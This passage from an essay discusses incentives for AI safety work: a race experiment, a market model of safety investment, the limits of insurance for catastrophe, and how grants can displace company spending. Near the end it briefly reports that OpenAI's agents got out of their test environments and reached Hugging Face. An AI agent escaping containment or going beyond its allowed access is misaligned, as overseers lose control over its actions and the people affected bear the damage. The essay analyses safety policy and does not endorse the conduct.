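In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a simple race and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

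Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which applied if she won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player reached it only by choosing unsafe development in every round. A player in the 60 percent group who chose it in half of the rounds had a 30 percent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

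The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

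The title therefore overstates the evidence, since the researchers had not planned to test the effect of falling behind. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how much more carefully people would have behaved without a competitor. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, while an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

The result still gives some reason to doubt that a better estimate of the danger would change behaviour by itself. The rules of the game set the exact risk, yet players seem to have paid more attention to each other than to whether the risk was 60 or 90 percent.

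### What customers will pay for

Competition can also encourage safety work when failures hurt the developer's customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it is willing to pay for a safer model or to train the model further itself.

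In the model, a business's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the second term is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. If β is 0.5, halving that second term takes four times as much data.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. The developer, however, may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. For example, suppose $3 million of safety training would save the customers $5 million. The developer has to pay for the training before it negotiates its fees. If it expects to recover only half the savings, or $2.5 million, it won't do the training.

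In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a very strict one could slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market. He limits his analysis to minor errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can count complaints about its chatbot and use them to negotiate, but it can't do the same with averted catastrophes.

### What an insurance premium would cover

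Insurance can make companies pay for the probability of a loss, even if the loss never happens. An insurer charges roughly the expected loss plus a margin for its costs and uncertainty, so a company that becomes safer can save money even in a year when nothing would have gone wrong. Insurers have the data to estimate expected losses for driverless cars, because crashes are common and Waymo publishes its mileage.

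An insurer covering an AI catastrophe would face the same uncertainty as the manager with the $1 billion budget. The expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe is $10 billion a year if the yearly chance is 1 percent, and $1 billion if it is 0.1 percent. The insurer could charge a high premium to be safe, but the company would then be paying for the insurer's uncertainty as well as the expected loss.

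Insurers also limit how much they will pay out. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a policy covers the first $10 billion. The expected payout is $100 million a year, so cutting the chance by a fifth would lower a fair premium by $20 million. The same cut is worth $2 billion to the world, because the other 99 percent of the loss is uninsured. Insurance would pay nothing if a catastrophe killed everyone, since no one could make a claim.

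Requiring companies to buy insurance could still improve ordinary safety. Even a limited policy would give the insurer a reason to inspect a company's defences and charge more if they were weak. But the premium would reflect damage only up to the policy's limit, and managers could save more by preventing frequent small losses than by reducing the chance of a very rare disaster.

### Safety work a company would have done anyway

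The value of a safety programme also depends on what AI companies would have done without it. Suppose a donor gives outside researchers $10 million to build better monitoring for AI agents. If an AI company would otherwise have spent $8 million on the same work, and now spends that money on capability research, the grant has added only $2 million of safety work and has indirectly funded $8 million of capability research.

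This displacement is most likely when the work has commercial value. Customers want agents that don't delete their files, and since the Hugging Face breach, companies have had a stronger reason to keep agents inside their test environments. Donors might therefore achieve more by funding work that companies have little reason to do, such as research on ways to verify an international treaty or more ambitious alignment research that won't help sell the next model.

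Overlapping work can still be useful. Outside researchers may finish a year earlier than the company would have, or publish a method that less careful companies also use. If the method makes monitoring cheaper, companies may do more of it. People who care about preventing catastrophe may also notice that a repair only hides a fault, when a team that has to improve a score by the end of the month might accept the repair.

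Safety work can also displace later safety work by preventing the incidents that would have prompted it. If better monitoring had stopped OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face, the company might not have paused training or moved compute to safety that summer. Prevention can keep managers and governments from noticing a growing danger until an incident is too large to contain.

This is a poor reason to leave known faults alone. Small incidents can hurt people, and nobody can be sure in advance that an incident will stay small. A company may also respond to one by fixing only the fault that caused it, and public concern can fade, as it did after Hurricane Katrina. Working out whether preventing an incident did more good than harm would require estimating both the damage it would have caused and the precautions it would have prompted.
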